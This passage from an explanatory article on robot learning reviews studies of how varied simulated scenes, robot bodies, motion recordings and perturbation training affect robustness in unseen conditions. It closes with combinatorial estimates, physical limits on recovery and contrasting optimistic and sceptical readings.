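| Training scenes | Success in training scenes | Success in 50 unseen scenes |
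|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% |

Variety helped, but less than practice itself. Before any practice in simulation, the model succeeded in 9.6% of attempts in the unseen scenes. Practising in one scene raised the success rate by 43.6 percentage points, and adding the other 49 scenes raised it by a further 24.7. Even the single scene offered some variety, because the training used domain randomisation for the lighting, the camera and the starting positions.

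Almost all the benefit of extra scenes came from the first 25. Choi and colleagues suspect that the benefit levels off partly because agents get less practice in each scene, which would also explain why success in the training scenes fell. More computing might therefore allow further scenes to keep improving results.

The curve also flattened at a lower level, with success peaking at about 63%, when the test scenes used scanned real objects or objects from a different generator. In three hand-made scenes, success reached 74.3% with 100 training scenes and was still rising.

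Training in all 100 scenes raised success on a real arm from 21.7% to 75%, measured over 120 attempts before training and 120 after. The training therefore transferred to reality, but the result doesn't show how much the variety of scenes contributed, because no policy trained in fewer scenes was tested on the real arm.

Other experiments with generated worlds found similar results, though the gains levelled off at different points. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) spread 1,000 demonstrations of cup stacking over 10 to 1,000 worlds, and success in 100 unseen scenes kept improving as the number of worlds increased. Adding demonstrations in a fixed set of worlds gradually stopped helping. In *UrbanVerse* (2025), a wheeled robot navigated unseen places better as the number of training street layouts grew, but it did worse in scenes designed by artists than in scenes from the generator that had produced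 its training worlds.

The quality of the worlds matters as well as their number. *SAGE* (2026) compares its scene generator, which checks each scene in a physics simulation, with two others. Policies trained on the other generators' scenes succeeded less than a third as often as those trained on SAGE's, with the same number of scenes and demonstrations.

### Variety helps most with similar changes

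In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) varied objects and scenes separately while a simulated arm practised picking things up. Practising with one object in more scenes helped the arm in new scenes, but even 16 scenes hardly helped it with new objects. Practising with more objects, each in a single scene, helped with both new objects and new scenes. A new object may need a different grip, while a new scene mainly looks different.

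Similarity between objects also mattered. The model succeeded more often with forks and knives once training included spatulas, which need a similar grip. But the same learning method made it much worse with wine bottles, even after training on 144 combinations of object and scene, so a rising average success rate can hide a decline on some objects.

Across the range from 1 to 144 combinations, the largest gains were 58 points for familiar objects in new scenes and 39 points for new objects. But each combination added 200 practice attempts, so these figures don't separate the effect of variety from that of more practice. Varying the tasks may help more than varying objects or scenes. In *SimFoundry* (2026), adding varied objects to simulated training raised average success on real robots by 17%, varied scenes by 21% and varied tasks by 40%.

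Korniak and colleagues designed their training to imitate a fleet of robots that pool their experience and then all receive an improved policy. A real fleet would also encounter variation that nobody had thought to simulate. But a simulator can immediately detect whether an attempt succeeded and reset the objects. With real robots, people or extra software have to do both, and Choi and colleagues note that most training of this kind has therefore stayed within a few scenes.

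### One policy for many bodies

An injured leg or a worn motor changes the agent's own body. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) used 1,012 computer-generated robots with two, four or six legs. It set aside a fifth of them for testing and trained a separate expert policy for each of the rest. A single network then learned to imitate all the experts, using a description of whichever body it was controlling.

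For robots with four or six legs, performance on unseen bodies stopped improving at about 100 training bodies, but for humanoids, which are harder to balance, it was still improving at the largest number tested, about 280. More data could not make up for having fewer bodies: with only 5% of the training bodies, quadrupling the data brought nearly all the improvement that extra data could give.

The network also controlled two real robots that were not in its training set. When the researchers restricted one rear knee of the four-legged robot, it walked with a stable limp. Training had included this kind of change, since the simulated robots varied in how far their joints could bend. All the simulated training took place on flat ground, and the curves measure general walking performance, not recovery from tripping.

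Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, trained a policy on even more bodies. They started with 50 legged robots and altered them more and more during training, producing up to 10 million bodies. The policy also worked on real robots it had not trained on.

Policies for robot arms seem to need training on many more bodies than policies for four-legged walkers. *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on recordings from about 800,000 generated arms. The policy completed 63.0% of tasks with unseen arms in unseen scenes. This fell to 56.5% with half as many training arms and 36.2% with an eighth as many, so success was still rising with the number of arms, but less steeply. However, each arm had only one or two recordings, so removing arms also removed data.

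The form of a policy's input can matter more than the number of robot bodies it trains on. The policy in *OmniAct* receives the position and axis of every joint relative to each camera. Another system, trained on the same recordings without this information, scored 57.9% in simulation, nearly as high as the full system. On a real arm near the edge of the training range, it failed all 20 attempts, while the full system succeeded in 13.

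Some robustness may not need this kind of practice. Fan and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, control unseen robot arms. On a smaller sample of tasks, it succeeded 41% of the time, and 55% with twice as many steps. Their own policy succeeded 65% of the time on the same kinds of task within the shorter limit. GPT-6 Astra often recovered from failure by trying something different, which works if a cup is still on the table but not if the robot is falling over.

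### Learning from 611 hours of human movement

For a humanoid, variety can come from recordings of people. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) converted 611 hours of human movement, including dancing, fighting and limping, into target poses for a G1 robot. A single policy learned to follow them in simulation. It was scored on every frame, so it received constant guidance however varied the movements were.

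More recordings, a larger network and more computation each improved the results. The main test used 7,016 clips of movement types missing from the training. The smallest network followed 98.0% of them and the largest 99.6%, so failures fell from about 140 clips to about 28. On the real robot, the policy completed 123 of 124 movements.

This is strong evidence that a policy can perform movements it never practised, but weaker evidence that it can react to surprises, because the main test changed the movement the robot had to follow, not the floor or the load. When Luo and colleagues ran the same clips in a different simulator, the failure rate rose from 0.4% to 1.5%. On the real robot, the feet strayed from their targets by an average of 54 mm, compared with 29 mm in simulation.

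The policy can also withstand strong pushes, but its training already included random pushes. Luo and colleagues say it may still lose its balance under more extreme conditions.

### Training for robustness on purpose

In most of these experiments, robustness was a side effect of varied training. Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, trained for it directly. They defined 28 perturbations for the simulated LIBERO tasks, 12 affecting the instruction and 16 affecting the camera image, and held nine of them back for testing. Their training has two stages:

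1. The model learns from demonstrations with altered instructions and then with altered images. The alterations become stronger as training goes on.
2. It learns from the original demonstrations again, to recover any precision it has lost.

They compared this with mixing altered and unaltered demonstrations in a single stage. The table shows success rates for OpenVLA.

| Perturbations | Before | One mixed stage | Two stages |
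|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, practised | 47.1% | 65.6% | 68.1% |
| Instructions, held back | 44.9% | 52.7% | 55.8% |
| Images, practised | 47.0% | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Images, held back | 68.6% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

The benefit extended to instruction perturbations the model had not practised, but it was about half as large. Most of the benefit came from the altered demonstrations themselves, since a single mixed training stage worked nearly as well as two stages.

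Xie and colleagues interpret the last row as a sign that robustness to new visual changes is hard to learn. That conclusion seems too strong, because the held-back perturbations, which were forms of flickering noise, caused almost no drop in performance that training could have reduced. The model succeeded in 70.3% of tasks without perturbations and 68.6% with the held-back ones. A fair test would need unfamiliar visual changes that lower the success rate substantially.

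Training on altered images sometimes fails to make a model robust to them. Random cropping cut OpenVLA's success to about 5%, and training on cropped images raised it by only a quarter of a percentage point. In a separate test with strong image noise, training on milder noise raised success from 0.8% to 1.0%, while a rival method trained on stronger noise reached 60.9%. Exposure to a mild disturbance may therefore not prepare a model for a severe one. A policy can also ignore what varies, as Jia and colleagues' box-catching robot ignored the size of the box.

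Models could also still fail often on instructions held back from training. When the instruction mentioned an irrelevant object, π0, a predecessor of π0.5, succeeded in 3% of tasks before the training and 23% after it. With ordinary instructions, it succeeded in 92.5%.

In a small test on a real arm, the training raised the number of successful attempts with perturbations from 31 to 66 out of 100. Most of these perturbations were of kinds practised in training. None of the 28 perturbations involves a push, a slip or a late command, so the study doesn't test fast physical reactions.

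### Ten factors and ten million combinations

Suppose ten features of a walking robot's world vary independently, such as friction, slope, load, motor strength and delay. If each has five levels, the number of combinations is

5^10 = 9,765,625

A real robot walking non-stop would need about three years to try every combination of features once, at ten seconds per combination. A simulator running 4,096 robots at once in real time would take under seven hours. With 20 features, the same simulator would need more than 7,000 years.

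Fortunately, a policy may not need to practise every combination. If each feature affects the robot separately, it only has to meet the 50 individual levels. If features interact in pairs, as when a heavy load is dangerous only on a slope, it has to meet every pair of levels. A given set of k levels turns up in a random world with a chance of 1 in 5^k, which gives these totals:

| Features that interact | Cases to meet | Random worlds for a 99% chance of meeting all |
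|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | about 40 |
| Two at a time | 1,125 | about 290 |
| Three at a time | 15,000 | about 1,800 |
| All ten | 9,765,625 | about 200 million |

This may be one reason some of the measured curves flatten after a few dozen scenes or a hundred bodies. But a policy can encounter a case once without learning from it, so it would need more practice than the table suggests.

Three other kinds of structure help. Neighbouring levels often need similar responses, so a robot that can walk on slopes of 5 and 15 degrees can probably manage 10. Different causes can also need the same response. A heavy load, a weak motor and a headwind all make a leg lag behind its target, and feedback control corrects the lag by pushing harder, whatever the cause. Finally, a policy with memory can estimate the ten features and adjust to them.

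Each kind of structure has exceptions. Friction has a threshold, so a foot that grips well at one level may slide at the next. Interactions also occur, as with the four-legged robot that withstood any single type of attack but fell when any two were combined. The greatest difficulty is an eleventh feature that the designers left out. If the simulator contains no loose paving stones, the robot will never meet one, however many random worlds it trains in.

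Practice with other changes may not fill such a gap, just as extra training on moved cameras did not help with rotated commands in LIBERO-RIG.

### Limits set by the body

Even a perfect policy can only use the forces that the robot's body and the ground allow. Suppose a shove sends a robot sideways at 0.5 metres per second on level ground. Its feet can slow it by at most

friction coefficient × g

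An agent moving at 0.5 m/s needs at least 0.07 seconds to stop on ground with a friction coefficient of 0.7. On ice with a coefficient of 0.05, it needs at least a second and slides 25 cm. Training cannot shorten these minimum times, but claws or spikes might.

The best evidence that today's robot bodies are good enough comes from remote operation and races, but neither tests whether a robot can recover from a stumble. Stiff robots also lack an animal's preflexes, and simulations by Gupta and colleagues suggest that some bodies make learning easier than others.

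Producing a suitable body at random is also difficult. Fan and colleagues set their program to generate realistic arms, but 84.4% of the arms failed a self-collision check, and 97.5% of the rest failed a check on whether they could grasp simple objects. Fewer than 1 in 250 passed both. Engineers choose their designs far more carefully, but the result shows how much a policy depends on a suitable body.

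### An optimistic and a sceptical reading

The case for optimism is that performance in unseen conditions rose as training became more varied in nearly all of these experiments. Humanoid walking and arm control were still improving at the largest numbers of bodies tested. Programs can now generate new worlds with little human work, and when someone discovers a new weakness, engineers can train agents on the conditions that reveal it.

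Animals also fail when conditions differ from those their ancestors met, so a robot could match their robustness without being ready for everything. It would have to handle mud, roots, shoves and faulty joints, which engineers can list and simulate.

A sceptic would say that most of these curves measure performance on new examples of familiar variation: more scenes from the same generator, more bodies from the same program, or more clips from the same collection of recordings. Performance tended to be lower when the test scenes or the simulator came from another source. The experiments also mostly measured whether a robot completed a task or followed a movement, not how quickly it recovered from a surprise.

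Researchers could test the two views by training walking robots on two, four, six or eight kinds of disturbance, with the same total practice, and then testing them on two further kinds. They would repeat this with different kinds left out, since a slippery floor, for example, may be more like a soft floor than like a late command. The optimist expects recovery from the unpractised kinds to improve steadily as the number of practised kinds grows, while the sceptic expects it to improve only when one of the practised kinds happens to need the same response.
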